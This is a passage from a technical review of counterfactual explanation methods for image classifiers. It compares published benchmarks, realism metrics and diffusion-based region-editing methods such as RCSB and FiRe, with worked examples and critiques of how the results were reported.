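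Because there is only one original per classifier, these shapes are illustrations and can't show what is typical of a task. Some of the classifiers also had very few examples. The shoe classifier's accuracy, for instance, was measured on 60 images, a fifth of its 300 examples.

The digit experiment also showed a weakness in using the discriminator to measure realism. Many counterfactuals of a 4 were digits with missing pieces. The researchers added a class of partly erased digits to the data and ran the search again. The new results scored as plausible, but to a person they didn't look like digits at all. A discriminator measures resemblance to its training data, so its score depends on what that data contains.

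### Five methods, every target class

A front for a single image can't show how often a method fails. In *Does Target Class Matter?*, Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026) reran five published methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with nine network architectures. They used 100 original images for each target class and tried every possible target.

Alibi-CF follows Wachter and colleagues, adjusting pixels under an L1 penalty without a generative model. Alibi-Proto-CF is the prototype method of Van Looveren and Klaise. The other three methods search the codes of a GAN. Min-Edit searches for a code whose image gives the wanted output, and C-Min-Edit adds a distance penalty. PIECE takes the features that the classifier computes just before its final layer and identifies those whose values in the original image would be unusual for the target class. It then searches for an image in which those features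 have changed.

The success ratio is the share of attempts that produced an image in the target class within the iteration limit.

| Method | MNIST success | MNIST L2 | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Min-Edit | 0.69 | 15.70 | 0.99 | 16.12 |
| Min-Edit | 0.62 | 15.84 | 0.98 | 16.13 |
| PIECE | 0.27 | 15.49 | 0.75 | 15.31 |
| alibi-CF | 0.61 | 5.42 | 0.92 | 32.12 |
| alibi-Proto-CF | 0.67 | 23.71 | 0.66 | 36.70 |

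The L2 columns average only the successful attempts, so a method that fails on hard cases can have a lower average than one that solves them, even if its images are no closer on the cases both solve. For example, suppose that with either method, five easy cases each need a distance of 5 and five hard cases each need 15. A method that solves all ten averages 10, while one that solves only the easy ones averages 5.

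PIECE's lead in similarity may depend on which cases it solved. It has the smallest L2 distance on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST its average distance is 0.21 smaller than C-Min-Edit's. But on MNIST, PIECE succeeded in 27% of attempts and C-Min-Edit in 69%, so the difference could easily come from leaving failed attempts out of the averages. A fair comparison would use only the cases that both methods solved.

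On MNIST, alibi-Proto-CF changed the digits more than alibi-CF did, and the extra 6% of cases it solved can't explain the whole gap in average distance. If it had matched alibi-CF's distance of 5.42 on every case that alibi-CF solved, the extra cases would need an average distance of about 210 to bring its overall average to 23.71. With pixel values between 0 and 1, two MNIST images can't be more than 28 apart.

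The success ratios also depend partly on the software and the time allowed. For one of the six MNIST networks, Kareem and colleagues converted the same weights for use in two software libraries, and alibi-CF failed on almost every attempt with the converted network. If that network contributed nearly nothing to the average of 0.61, the average for the other five was about 0.73. More generally, they attribute failures to the iteration limit, overly restrictive search settings and bugs in the published code.

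Success also depended heavily on the target class. PIECE turned a 4 into a 9 in 57% of attempts but a 7 into a 6 in only 9%. Excluding attempts that ran out of time raised these figures to 78% and 17%, so the time limit doesn't explain the difference. If an image counts as a success when at least one target works, PIECE's success rate on MNIST rises from 27% to 79%, and alibi-Proto-CF's from 67% to 100%. A paper that tests only the easiest target for each image can therefore report a high flip rate for a method that fails on most other targets.

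### Measures of realism that disagree

Kareem and colleagues scored the realism of the successful images in several ways. Two of the scores, IM1 and IM2, come from Van Looveren and Klaise and use autoencoders that have each seen only one class. For a counterfactual image $x'$ with original class $p$ and target class $q$,

$$\text{IM1} = \frac{\lVert x'-\text{AE}_q(x')\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x'-\text{AE}_p(x')\rVert_2^2+\epsilon}, \qquad \text{IM2} = \frac{\lVert \text{AE}_q(x')-\text{AE}(x')\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x'\rVert_1+\epsilon},$$

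where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. IM1 is below 1 if the target-class autoencoder rebuilds the image better than the original-class one does. IM2 is low if the target-class autoencoder and one trained on all classes rebuild the image in nearly the same way.

*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) measures the average distance from a counterfactual to a sample of training images of the target class. Kareem and colleagues adapted this measure for another score, replacing the distance with SSIM, so a higher value is better.

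They also proposed Moran's I, a statistic from geography that measures whether neighbouring places have similar values. For $n$ pixels with values $x_i$ and mean $\bar{x}$,

$$I = \frac{n}{W}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_j-\bar{x})}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is 1 if pixels $i$ and $j$ touch, including at a corner, and 0 otherwise, and $W$ is the sum of these weights. A value near 1 means smooth patches, 0 means random noise and −1 means a pattern in which neighbours are opposites. The statistic needs no trained network. In one attempt to turn a 7 into a 3, alibi-Proto-CF left a checkerboard in a corner of the image, and the value fell from 0.72 for the original to 0.45.

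These are the averages on MNIST:

| Method | IM1 (lower is better) | IM2 (lower is better) | SSIM to target class (higher is better) | Moran's I (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Min-Edit | 3.31 | 0.109 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Min-Edit | 3.46 | 0.108 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| PIECE | 3.03 | 0.088 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| alibi-CF | 1.60 | 0.111 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| alibi-Proto-CF | 1.08 | 0.253 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

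Alibi-Proto-CF has the best IM1 score of the five methods and the worst score on every other metric. It may do well on IM1 because its search already minimises an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and IM1 is a ratio of two such errors. A ratio above 1 means that a counterfactual still resembles its original class more than its target. All five averages are above 1, but this may not describe the typical counterfactual from the three GAN methods. Their standard deviations are about 10, so a few extreme ratios probably account for much of their averages.

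The metrics also disagree on individual images. The rank correlation between IM1 and SSIM to the target class was 0.014 over 22,877 MNIST counterfactuals and −0.066 on CIFAR-10. A strong negative correlation would have meant agreement. Moran's I and SSIM agreed slightly better, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.17.

Earlier work had already identified problems with the autoencoder scores. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, found that tiny, adversarial-like changes can produce a good IM1 score, which may help explain why alibi-CF comes second on it. They add that some classes are easier to reconstruct than others, so the choice of target class alone can change the score, and they cite evidence that IM2 fails to detect images unlike the training data. *DA-DGCEx* (2021) shows examples in which the less realistic of two counterfactuals gets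 the better IM1 score, while the more realistic one gets the better IM2 score.

Moran's I has its own limitations. Blurring an image generally raises the score. Changing the brightness or contrast of the whole image does not affect it, because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the variance. It also does not measure whether an image belongs to the intended class, so a perfect 7 offered as a "3" would score high. It is useful for detecting checkerboard patterns and noise, which is roughly how Kareem and colleagues propose using it.

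Newer measures don't settle the matter either. In Lenkiewicz and colleagues' experiment on faces, the older method REVISE had the best log density of the three methods but by far the worst FID (443, against 124 and 105), and the method with the best FID had the worst density. Density is measured on the code and FID on the finished pictures, so a probable code can apparently still produce a poor picture. Hvilshøj and colleagues recommend reporting several measures together. This helps if each detects a different fault, but someone still has to look at the images when the measures contradict each other.

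### The classifier's part in the trade-off

Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) found in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* that distance and flip rate depend on the classifier as well as the method. They applied one search procedure to many classifiers, each with two parts. A pretrained, frozen encoder turned the image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a linear head assigned the embedding to a class. The search moved the embedding towards the runner-up class, within a fixed radius, and stopped when the label changed.

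On MNIST, classifiers built on two encoders (ResNet-50 and ViT) differed by about 1 percentage point in accuracy and by 65 points in flip rate. Scale may explain part of the gap in flip rate. All the classifiers for a dataset had the same search radius, but one encoder's embeddings can be more spread out than another's, which makes that radius relatively smaller.

A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the encoder and retraining only the head from different random starting points. With ViT on MNIST, accuracy varied by 1 point across the heads and the flip rate by 22 points. With ResNet-50 on chest X-rays, the figures were 2 and 22 points. With ViT on chest X-rays, however, the flip rate varied by only 6 points. With a third encoder, DINOv2, accuracy varied by 14 points, so those heads were not equally good classifiers.

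For example, suppose equal numbers of cats and dogs lie on a line, with the cats at 0 and the dogs at 4, and the search can move up to 2.5 units. A head with its boundary at 1 classifies every animal correctly, but only the cats are close enough to flip, so the flip rate is 50%. A head with its boundary at 2 is just as accurate, and its flip rate is 100% because every animal is within reach. The flip rates differ because a counterfactual search depends on how far each image is from the boundary, which doesn't affect accuracy as long as the image is on the correct side. Gemou and colleagues likewise found that heads closer to the one with the widest margin between the classes generally had higher flip rates and shorter distances.

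In the example, a cat that has just crossed the boundary at 2 is still far from any real dog. Gemou and colleagues therefore measured two things for each embedding $z$. They estimated the distance to the boundary as

$$d_{\text{bd}}(z) \approx \frac{|g(z)|}{\lVert\nabla g(z)\rVert_2},$$

where $g$ is the difference between the scores of the top two classes. They measured data support as the distance to the 20th-nearest training example of the target class, with a shorter distance meaning more support. The distance to the boundary predicted flips and distances much better than accuracy did, and adding data support improved the predictions further.

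Their search moved embeddings and never produced an image, and an embedding that flips the prediction may not correspond to a realistic picture. They also tested only linear heads on frozen encoders, and always aimed for the runner-up class, which is probably the easiest target. Their average distance includes failed searches, so a search that stops after a short move lowers the average without producing a counterfactual. This is the opposite of the fault in Kareem and colleagues' table.

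In the five-method comparison, the two alibi methods ran in one software library and the three GAN methods in another. For all but one architecture, Kareem and colleagues trained a separate network for each library. The two versions' accuracies differed by about 1 point or less for most architectures and by up to 5.3 points on CIFAR-10. If retraining a head alone can move the flip rate by 22 points, some of the difference between the alibi methods and the GAN methods may come from the networks they explained.

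## Limiting where and how much a diffusion model changes the image

The GAN methods in Kareem and colleagues' comparison rebuild the whole image from a code. A diffusion model lets the search start from the original image and redraw only as much of it as necessary.

Because a diffusion model has learned to remove noise a little at a time, it can turn pure noise into a new picture through hundreds of small denoising steps, and a classifier's gradient can steer those steps. If $z_t$ is the image with $t$ steps of noise left, the model predicts a mean $\mu(z_t)$ and a covariance $\Sigma(z_t)$ for the next, cleaner image, and the program draws that image from

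$$z_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(\mu(z_t) - \Sigma(z_t)\,\nabla L(z_t),\; \Sigma(z_t)\bigr),$$

where the loss $L$ is high when the target probability is low. Subtracting the gradient of $L$ moves each step towards the target class.

*Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) builds on this with a method called DiME. It adds 60 of 200 steps' worth of noise to the original image, then removes it under guidance. The loss also includes a perceptual distance from the original, so both criteria act at every step. Because the explained classifier was trained only on clean images, its gradient on a noisy one is unreliable. DiME therefore denoises the current image completely before each guided step and computes the gradient on the result. As *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) points out, this requires a whole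 diffusion process per step, or about 1,800 denoising steps per counterfactual image. If the class doesn't change, DiME raises the weight of the classification loss from 8 to 10 and then to 15, much as Wachter and colleagues raised λ.

The same group's next method, ACE, starts from an adversarial attack and uses a diffusion model to turn the perturbation into a meaningful change. A final inpainting step keeps most of the original pixels. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, tested the effect of this step on smile edits in CelebA-HQ, a set of face photographs. Without it, the flip rate hardly changed (95.7% against 95.0%), but face similarity, measured in the feature space of a face-recognition network, fell from 0.89 to 0.80, and FID rose from 3.2 to 26.1. Copying original pixels lowers FID however the edited part looks, so a low FID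 is weak evidence of realism for any method that edits only a small region.

### Too much noise or too little

The amount of noise controls how much of the original image remains. With little noise, the model can barely change the face. With a lot of noise, it can draw a different mouth, but it also redraws the hair and the background.

Jeanneret and colleagues put numbers on this with TIME, a method that needs only the classifier's predictions. TIME fits a text code for the image generator Stable Diffusion to the images that the classifier assigns to each class. It adds noise to the original under the code of the original class and removes it under the code of the target class. The guidance scale sets how strongly the codes steer the generator. These are the results for 1,000 faces, with 50 steps as the maximum amount of noise:

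| Noise steps | Flip rate, guidance 3 | Face similarity | Flip rate, guidance 5 | Face similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30.1% | 0.90 | 50.1% | 0.82 |
| 30 | 62.1% | 0.81 | 80.8% | 0.73 |
| 35 | 87.1% | 0.72 | 95.0% | 0.63 |

More noise and stronger guidance both raise the flip rate but reduce similarity. When an attempt fails, the paper recommends raising the guidance before the noise, though its own figures weakly favor raising the noise first. Starting from 30 noise steps and a guidance of 3, stronger guidance raises the flip rate by 19 points and lowers similarity by 0.08, while five more noise steps raise the flip rate by 25 points and lower similarity by 0.09.

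TIME adds noise to the whole image. A program that adds noise only around the mouth can add as much as it needs to change the class without altering the background.

### Replacing one region

The first work on editing single regions did not use a generative model. In 2019, Goyal and colleagues proposed replacing parts of the original image with parts of a real photograph of the target class. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) describes and extends the procedure. An intermediate layer of the classifier represents each image as a 7 by 7 grid of cells, each with a list of features. The program tries all 49 × 49 = 2,401 ways of replacing one cell of the original with one cell of the other photograph. It keeps the replacement that most increases the probability of the target class, and repeats this until the predicted class changes.

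The best replacement can make no sense, such as a bird's head where the wing was. Vandenhende and colleagues therefore add a term that favours exchanges between matching body parts, using a separate network to measure the match. They also draw cells from several photographs. Because the method exchanges features, the user sees matching regions highlighted in two photographs and has to imagine the altered bird.

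Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, generate new content for the region instead. They were dissatisfied with counterfactual images like one that turned a jay into a bulbul. It changed the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption, so nobody could tell which change had mattered. In their formulation, the program samples an image $x$ from

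$$p\bigl(x \mid \arg\max_{k} f_k(x) = y,\; (1-R)\odot x = (1-R)\odot x^*\bigr),$$

where $x^*$ is the original, $y$ the target class, $f_k$ the probability of class $k$ and $R$ a mask that equals 1 inside the chosen region and 0 elsewhere. The first condition is effectiveness. The second forces every pixel outside the region to stay exactly as it was, which turns the search into inpainting, the task of filling in a missing part of a picture, with the classifier's target class as an extra condition.

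Their method, RCSB, uses a model related to diffusion models and trained on pairs of masked and complete images. It first fills the region with a mixture of noise and original content, usually 60% noise. In each of the 100 steps that follow, the model predicts the finished image, and RCSB computes the classifier's gradient on that prediction because the gradient on the noisy filling gave poor results. It smooths the gradient over successive steps, scales it by the size of the first gradient and moves the filling in that direction. The share of noise still determines how much of the original is preserved, but only inside the region.

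RCSB chooses the region with an attribution method called Integrated Gradients, which scores each pixel's contribution to the original prediction. Because the highest-scoring pixels are scattered across the image, RCSB divides the image into small squares, adds up the absolute scores in each, and keeps the squares with the highest totals until they cover a set share of the image, such as 10%. In a photograph of a squirrel, this selects the head. The user can also draw the region by hand or have a segmentation program outline a named object.

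### S³ and COUT

Sobieski and colleagues report two measures that suit photographs of any subject. For similarity they use S³, which compares the two images through SimSiam, a network that learned to represent images without class labels. If $r$ and $r'$ are its representations of the original and the counterfactual image,

$$S^3 = \frac{r \cdot r'}{\lVert r\rVert_2\,\lVert r'\rVert_2},$$

which is the cosine of the angle between them and has a maximum of 1.

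COUT (counterfactual transition) measures sparsity through the classifier. A program starts from the original, $x^{(0)}$, and inserts the counterfactual's pixels in $M$ steps, beginning with those that changed most, until it reaches the full counterfactual $x^{(M)}$. For each class $k$ it averages the probability along the way,

$$\text{AUPC}_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\frac{f_k(x^{(m)})+f_k(x^{(m+1)})}{2}, \qquad \text{COUT} = \text{AUPC}_{y}-\text{AUPC}_{y^*},$$

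with $y$ the target class and $y^*$ the original class. (The paper prints a minus sign inside the sum. The terms would then cancel except for the first and last, and the path would make no difference, so the plus sign must be what they meant.)

Suppose there are two classes and each of four steps inserts a quarter of the pixels. The table gives the target probability after each step for three invented edits:

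| Edit | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | COUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong change to the mouth | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Faint changes everywhere | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.25 |
| Weak change to the mouth | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.08 |

For the strong mouth edit, the four averages of neighbouring probabilities are 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. Their mean is 0.80 for the target class and therefore 0.20 for the original class, a difference of 0.60. The faint edit ends at the same probability, but most of its path lies on the original class's side of the boundary. The weak mouth edit crosses the boundary at once but still scores low because it ends only slightly past the boundary. COUT therefore gives higher scores to edits that have a strong effect and achieve nearly all of it with a few large pixel changes.

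Limiting the edit to a region helps with this almost automatically. If the steps run through all the pixels, as in this example, an edit that covers 10% of the image is complete after a tenth of the path.

### What the region limit achieved on ImageNet

The tests used about 2,000 ImageNet photographs for each of three pairs of similar animals, and ResNet-50 was the classifier being explained. The hardest pair was zebra and sorrel (a reddish-brown horse). LDCE, one of the older methods, runs diffusion on a compressed version of the image.

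| Method | FID | S³ | COUT | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, L1 | 84.5 | 0.92 | −0.45 | 47.0% |
| ACE, L2 | 67.7 | 0.90 | −0.25 | 81.0% |
| LDCE | 84.2 | 0.78 | −0.06 | 88.0% |
| DVCE | 33.1 | 0.62 | −0.21 | 57.8% |
| RCSB, 10% of the image | 8.0 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 94.7% |
| RCSB, 20% | 9.5 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| RCSB, 30% | 13.0 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 99.7% |

ACE with the L1 distance kept the images most similar but flipped fewer than half of them. RCSB kept them slightly less similar and flipped nearly all of them. Across RCSB's settings, a larger region raised the flip rate but lowered S³, so choosing the region's size still involves a trade-off between similarity and effectiveness. The 10% setting also used twice the guidance strength of the other two. At equal strength, the small region would probably have flipped even fewer images.

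The older methods already flipped between 77% and 100% of the images of cheetahs and cougars and of Egyptian and Persian cats. RCSB flipped at least 99.9%, and its 10% setting also matched or beat all the older methods on S³, scoring 0.92 on the first pair and 0.87 on the second.

The gains in FID and COUT are harder to interpret because 70% to 90% of the pixels are copied from the original image. Sobieski and colleagues also tested RePaint, an older inpainting model, with the same regions and guidance. On zebras and sorrels, its COUT was 0.77, slightly higher than for the three RCSB settings in the table, and its flip rate was 99.3%, but its S³ was only 0.55 and its FID was 63.8. The restricted region and the guidance therefore seem to account for most of the high COUT and flip rate, while the better inpainting model seems to account for the realism and similarity.

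### FiRe: one noise level and two masks

RCSB fixes its region before the search begins. *MaskDiME* (2026) recomputes the region from the classifier's gradients while the noise decreases. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FiRe*, object that a decreasing noise level changes what the search can do as it proceeds. Early on it can redraw a lot but has poor control over where, and later it has good control but little freedom. FiRe stays at one intermediate level. It mixes the original $x$ with noise $n$,

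$$z = (1-t)\,x + t\,n, \qquad t = 0.4,$$

and then revises this noisy state up to 15 times. A generative network called Pixel Mean Flow predicts a clean image from the noisy state in a single pass, which avoids DiME's nested denoising.

Each round begins with the current clean image. The program computes how strongly each pixel affects the score of the target class, averaging over 20 slightly noisy copies of the image. It selects the pixels with the strongest effect, keeps the largest connected patch among them and widens that patch by a couple of pixels. It selects 5% of the pixels for smiles and 12% for age on the CelebA faces, and 20% for chest X-rays.

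The program uses this patch to make two masks. The hard mask is the union of all the patches so far. The program can change the noisy state inside this mask, and it resets the state outside to its starting value. If the hard mask contained only the newest patch, a half-finished change could disappear when the patch moved. The soft mask contains only the newest patch, with blurred edges. It determines which parts of the predicted image appear in the visible picture, and the rest comes from the original.

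The program then moves the noisy state against the gradient of a loss that combines the target class, the perceptual distance to the original and a penalty for local artefacts. After the first round, which uses 0.3 of the base strength $\eta$, the strength in round $k$ is

$$\eta_k = \eta\cdot\frac{k}{K-1}\cdot\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{0.85-p}{0.85}\right),$$

where $p$ is the current target probability and $K$ is the maximum number of rounds, with counting from zero. At $k=7$ and $K=15$, an image at 0.17 gets a push of 0.4η, while one at 0.765 gets only 0.05η. Stubborn images thus get more force as time runs out, and images close to the goal get less. The search stops when $p$ reaches 0.85, some way past the decision boundary at 0.5.

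The table shows the flip rate with the face similarity after it, for FiRe and the two strongest competitors. CelebA-HQ has the larger pictures.

| Task | FiRe | MaskDiME | RCSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smile | 100.0%, 0.93 | 100.0%, 0.91 | 99.8%, 0.91 |
| CelebA, age | 100.0%, 0.85 | 100.0%, 0.83 | 99.3%, 0.88 |
| CelebA-HQ, smile | 99.9%, 0.93 | 99.4%, 0.94 | 98.9%, 0.93 |
| CelebA-HQ, age | 99.9%, 0.90 | 99.6%, 0.88 | 99.4%, 0.96 |

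At flip rates this high, effectiveness hardly distinguishes the methods any more. Zeng and colleagues suggest that RCSB's fixed region can't adjust when the evidence moves as the image changes. Yet on both age tasks, RCSB kept the faces more similar to the originals than FiRe did. FiRe's advantage is clearer in FID, where it was best on all four tasks, and in the number of facial attributes changed, as measured by an outside classifier (1.71 on CelebA smiles, against 2.24 for RCSB and 2.78 for MaskDiME).

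It is also about three times as fast as MaskDiME, at 6.4 minutes for 1,000 images. That time does not include training the Pixel Mean Flow network, which took 20.4 hours for CelebA.

On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the task was to remove a pacemaker, which a classifier can use as a shortcut. FiRe and MaskDiME both flipped every image, with S³ scores of 0.951 and 0.935, while DiME flipped 97.7% with a score of 0.902. Average pixel change increased in the same order, from 0.049 for FiRe to 0.088 for DiME.

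FiRe's COUT is lower than RCSB's on every face task (for example, 0.62 against 0.83 for CelebA-HQ smiles). Zeng and colleagues attribute this to stopping early, and the COUT formula supports their explanation. In a two-class task, an edit that ends at a target probability of 0.85 can't score much above 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, however few pixels it changes.

### Which part of FiRe does the work

Zeng and colleagues added the parts one at a time on CelebA-HQ smiles:

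| Version | Flip rate | Face similarity | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guided step | 41.6% | 0.84 | 3.40 |
| 15 steps, decreasing noise | 90.3% | 0.85 | 2.98 |
| 15 steps, fixed noise | 95.2% | 0.88 | 2.95 |
| Fixed noise, MaskDiME-style mask | 93.7% | 0.88 | 1.75 |
| Fixed noise, FiRe's two masks | 99.9% | 0.91 | 1.44 |
| The same with adaptive guidance | 99.9% | 0.91 | 1.42 |
| Full method with early stopping | 99.9% | 0.93 | 1.22 |

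The MaskDiME-style mask reduced side effects but lowered the flip rate by 1.5 points, a trade-off one would expect from a restriction. FiRe's masks reduced side effects further and raised the flip rate, so letting changes accumulate appears to matter a good deal.

Early stopping lowered FID from 3.5 to 2.0, a surprisingly large gain in realism given that the guidance is already zero when the probability is above 0.85. The reason may be that further rounds still recompute the soft mask. Each new mask can hide one part of the finished edit and reveal another, which may push the probability back below 0.85 and restart the guidance.

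The results at different noise levels only partly fit the expectation that less noise preserves more of the image. At $t=0.8$ the flip rate stayed at 99.9%, while face similarity fell to 0.87 and the number of changed attributes rose to 2.20, as expected. At $t=0.2$ the flip rate dropped to 87.3%, also as expected. Zeng and colleagues say that so little noise preserves the input, but similarity was again 0.87 and the number of changed attributes was 3.16, the worst of the four levels they tried. Perhaps the images that couldn't reach the threshold were pushed harder and harder until the rounds ran out. In that case, too little freedom to make the right change can lower similarity as well as the flip rate.

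### Multiplying two experts

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* treats effectiveness and similarity as probability distributions and multiplies them. A "validity expert" gives high probability to images with the target attribute, and a "proximity expert" gives high probability to images near the original. The product is high only for images that both experts rate as probable. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so at each denoising step the program can add together an adjustment toward the target attribute and one toward the original image.

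This didn't work as it stood, because the pull towards the original grows without limit as the noise runs out and would restore the original completely. The method therefore computes a mask $M$ from a classifier's gradient and uses

$$n = M\odot n_{\text{validity}} + (1-M)\odot n_{\text{proximity}}$$

as the noise to remove. The validity expert predicts $n_{\text{validity}}$ for an image with the target attribute. The other term, $n_{\text{proximity}}$, is exactly the noise that separates the current state from the original, so removing it leads back to the original. Since $M$ is either 0 or 1, each location follows only one of the experts. In practice, the product has become another region limit.

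On CelebA smiles, the method had a mean pixel error of 0.0156, compared with 0.0227 for L-DVCE, a version of DVCE that works on compressed images. The method's flip rate was 97.9%, and L-DVCE's was 99.8%. A face-recognition network recognised the same person in 94.5% of the method's images and 95.1% of L-DVCE's, so the smaller pixel error didn't make the faces easier to recognise.

The validity expert is part of the generative model, which contains a layer of named concepts. Setting "smile" to 1 in that layer produces the change, while an external classifier supplies the mask and is used to check whether the prediction flips. This matters when the generative model and the classifier have learned different things about which features can occur together. When the target was a beard on a woman's face, L-DVCE added one and flipped the classifier's prediction in 74.8% of cases. The concept method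 left the faces almost unchanged and flipped the prediction in 1.3% of cases, because bearded women are rare in CelebA. The paper presents this as an advantage, and the concept method's images do look more natural. But L-DVCE's unnatural images reveal that the classifier will predict a beard on a woman's face, which can't be learned from the concept method's images.

### What a mask hides

Sobieski and colleagues argue that limiting the change to one region lets the user say with certainty what the new prediction depends on. Since nothing outside the region changed, the change inside it must have caused the flip. That is correct, but it doesn't show that the classifier relies mainly on that region.

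The linear classifier from the earlier worked example has a weight vector of length 1 and gives the original image a score of −2. Suppose the mouth covers 5% of a face photograph, with weights of total length 0.6, and the background covers the other 95%, with weights of total length 0.8. (The squares of the two lengths add up to 1.) The nearest counterfactual image is 2 units away and changes the mouth by 1.2 units and the background by 1.6. With a mask around the mouth, the search has to move 2/0.6 = 3.3 units, all of it in the mouth. The resulting image has a clear smile and an unchanged background, and a viewer would conclude that the classifier relies on the mouth.

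A mask based on gradients doesn't solve this. If the weights are even within each area, a single mouth pixel has about three times the weight of a single background pixel, so a mask that keeps the top 5% of pixels selects exactly the mouth. The background has more influence in total, but too little per pixel to be selected. Using a heatmap to limit where the edit can go excludes changes to overall colour or image quality in the same way.

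In experiments with RCSB, flips often succeeded in regions that nobody had chosen for their importance. Sobieski and colleagues paired images at random with irregular masks covering 10% to 20% of the area. On the three animal pairs, 87.6%, 96.6% and 96.9% of the images still flipped. With regions from eleven attribution methods, each covering 20%, the flip rate on zebras and sorrels ranged from 86.0% to 98.4%. Two well-known methods, Occlusion and GradCAM, did slightly worse (86.0% and 87.1%) than the random masks. A successful flip is therefore weak evidence that the region was the right one. In another example, recolouring either a cat's paws or its snout was enough to turn the prediction into "tiger", so someone who saw only one of the two images would not learn that the other change also works.

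Running the search in several regions and comparing the distances gives a better idea of how much each region influences the output. In the linear example, a mask that permits only background changes requires a change of 2/0.8 = 2.5 units, less than the 3.3 for the mouth, so the background has more influence.

Jeanneret and colleagues ran into this problem with a classifier that decides from street scenes whether a car should stop or drive on. ACE flipped the classifier's decision on 99.9% of the images with an S³ of 0.997, nearly perfect on both criteria, mainly through small edits such as changing the red lights. TIME flipped only 81.8%, with an S³ of 0.77, and altered most of each scene. Its images also suggested that objects in front of the car push the classifier towards "stop" and motion blur towards "drive on". The researchers considered ACE's edits accurate but too constrained to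 show what else the classifier had learned.

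## How far past the decision boundary to go

A search also needs a rule for when to stop. FiRe stopped at a target probability of 0.85, while the constrained search in the worked example stopped as soon as the class changed. The resulting image can be what *ECINN* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) calls a tipping-point counterfactual, which lies on the decision boundary, or a convincing counterfactual, which lies well inside the target class and is classified as such with high confidence.

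Hvilshøj and colleagues give the example of a cat that the search turns into a dog. At the tipping point, its ears are somewhere between a cat's and a dog's, so a viewer may not see what they are turning into. A convincing counterfactual shows the dog's ears, though it may exaggerate the change. They recommend showing both the tipping-point image and the convincing one.

Their method explains one family of classifiers, invertible neural networks. Such a network turns an image into a code without losing any information, so running it backwards turns any code into an image. It assigns an image to the class whose centre lies nearest to the code. Write $h$ for the network and $\Delta$ for the step from the average code of the original class to the average code of the target class. The counterfactual image is

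$$x' = h^{-1}\bigl(h(x) + \alpha\Delta\bigr).$$

A formula gives the value $\alpha_0$ that puts the code on the boundary. For the convincing image, the method uses a rule of thumb, $\alpha_1 = 4/5 + \alpha_0/2$. If the original's code is at the centre of its class, $\alpha_0$ is 0.5 and $\alpha_1$ is 1.05, which is just past the centre of the target class. The rule fails to flip the class when $\alpha_0$ is above 1.6, but this would only happen if the code were very far from the boundary. Hvilshøj and colleagues found that the rule worked in practice.

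In one test, handwritten digits had random labels, and the height of a white pixel near the top left corner indicated the label. At the tipping point the pixel almost vanished, which showed that it had to go but not what had to replace it. In the convincing counterfactual it reappeared at the height for the target class. With the real labels, a person could have taken many of the tipping-point digits for either class. On faces, some of the convincing images looked unrealistic, especially where a mouth had to open or close.

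### The learned boundary and the true one

Cao and colleagues, who presented the method LeapFactual at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, gave another reason not to stop at the boundary. The boundary a classifier has learned may differ from the true boundary, where the correct label changes. A search that stops just past the learned boundary may then return a "6" that lacks the features of a real 6.

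Suppose images of 8s and 6s lie along a line, with a typical 8 at 0 and a typical 6 at 5. The true boundary is at 3, but the classifier has learned to put it at 2. A search that starts from the 8 and stops at 2.1 returns an image that is still an 8 but that the classifier labels "6". By Freiesleben's definitions, this image is both a counterfactual and an adversarial example. A search that starts from the 6 crosses the true boundary before the learned one, so the image it returns at 1.9 really is an 8. With two classes, a misplaced boundary therefore causes the classifier to mislabel tipping-point images in only one direction.

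### Lifting, landing and leaps

LeapFactual searches the codes of a generative model. Cao and colleagues treat each code as a mixture of class information, such as which digit the image shows, and residual information, such as the handwriting. An ideal counterfactual would change the digit and keep the handwriting.

To separate the two, they use flow matching, which trains a network to carry points from one cloud to another. One cloud is Gaussian noise. The other consists of the codes of images that the explained classifier assigns to a class $c$. Each training step picks a noise point $z_0$, a code $z_1$ and a time $t$ between 0 and 1, and finds the point $z = (1-t)z_0 + t z_1$ on the straight line between them. (The full method can add a little noise to $z$.) From $t$, $z$ and $c$, the network $v_\psi$ has to predict the step from one end of the line to the other, so training minimises

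$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert v_\psi(t, z, c) - (z_1 - z_0)\bigr\rVert^2.$$

Many such lines pass near any given point, and the network learns their average direction. Following these directions from $t=0$ to $t=1$ turns noise into a code typical of class $c$, and following them backwards turns a code into noise.

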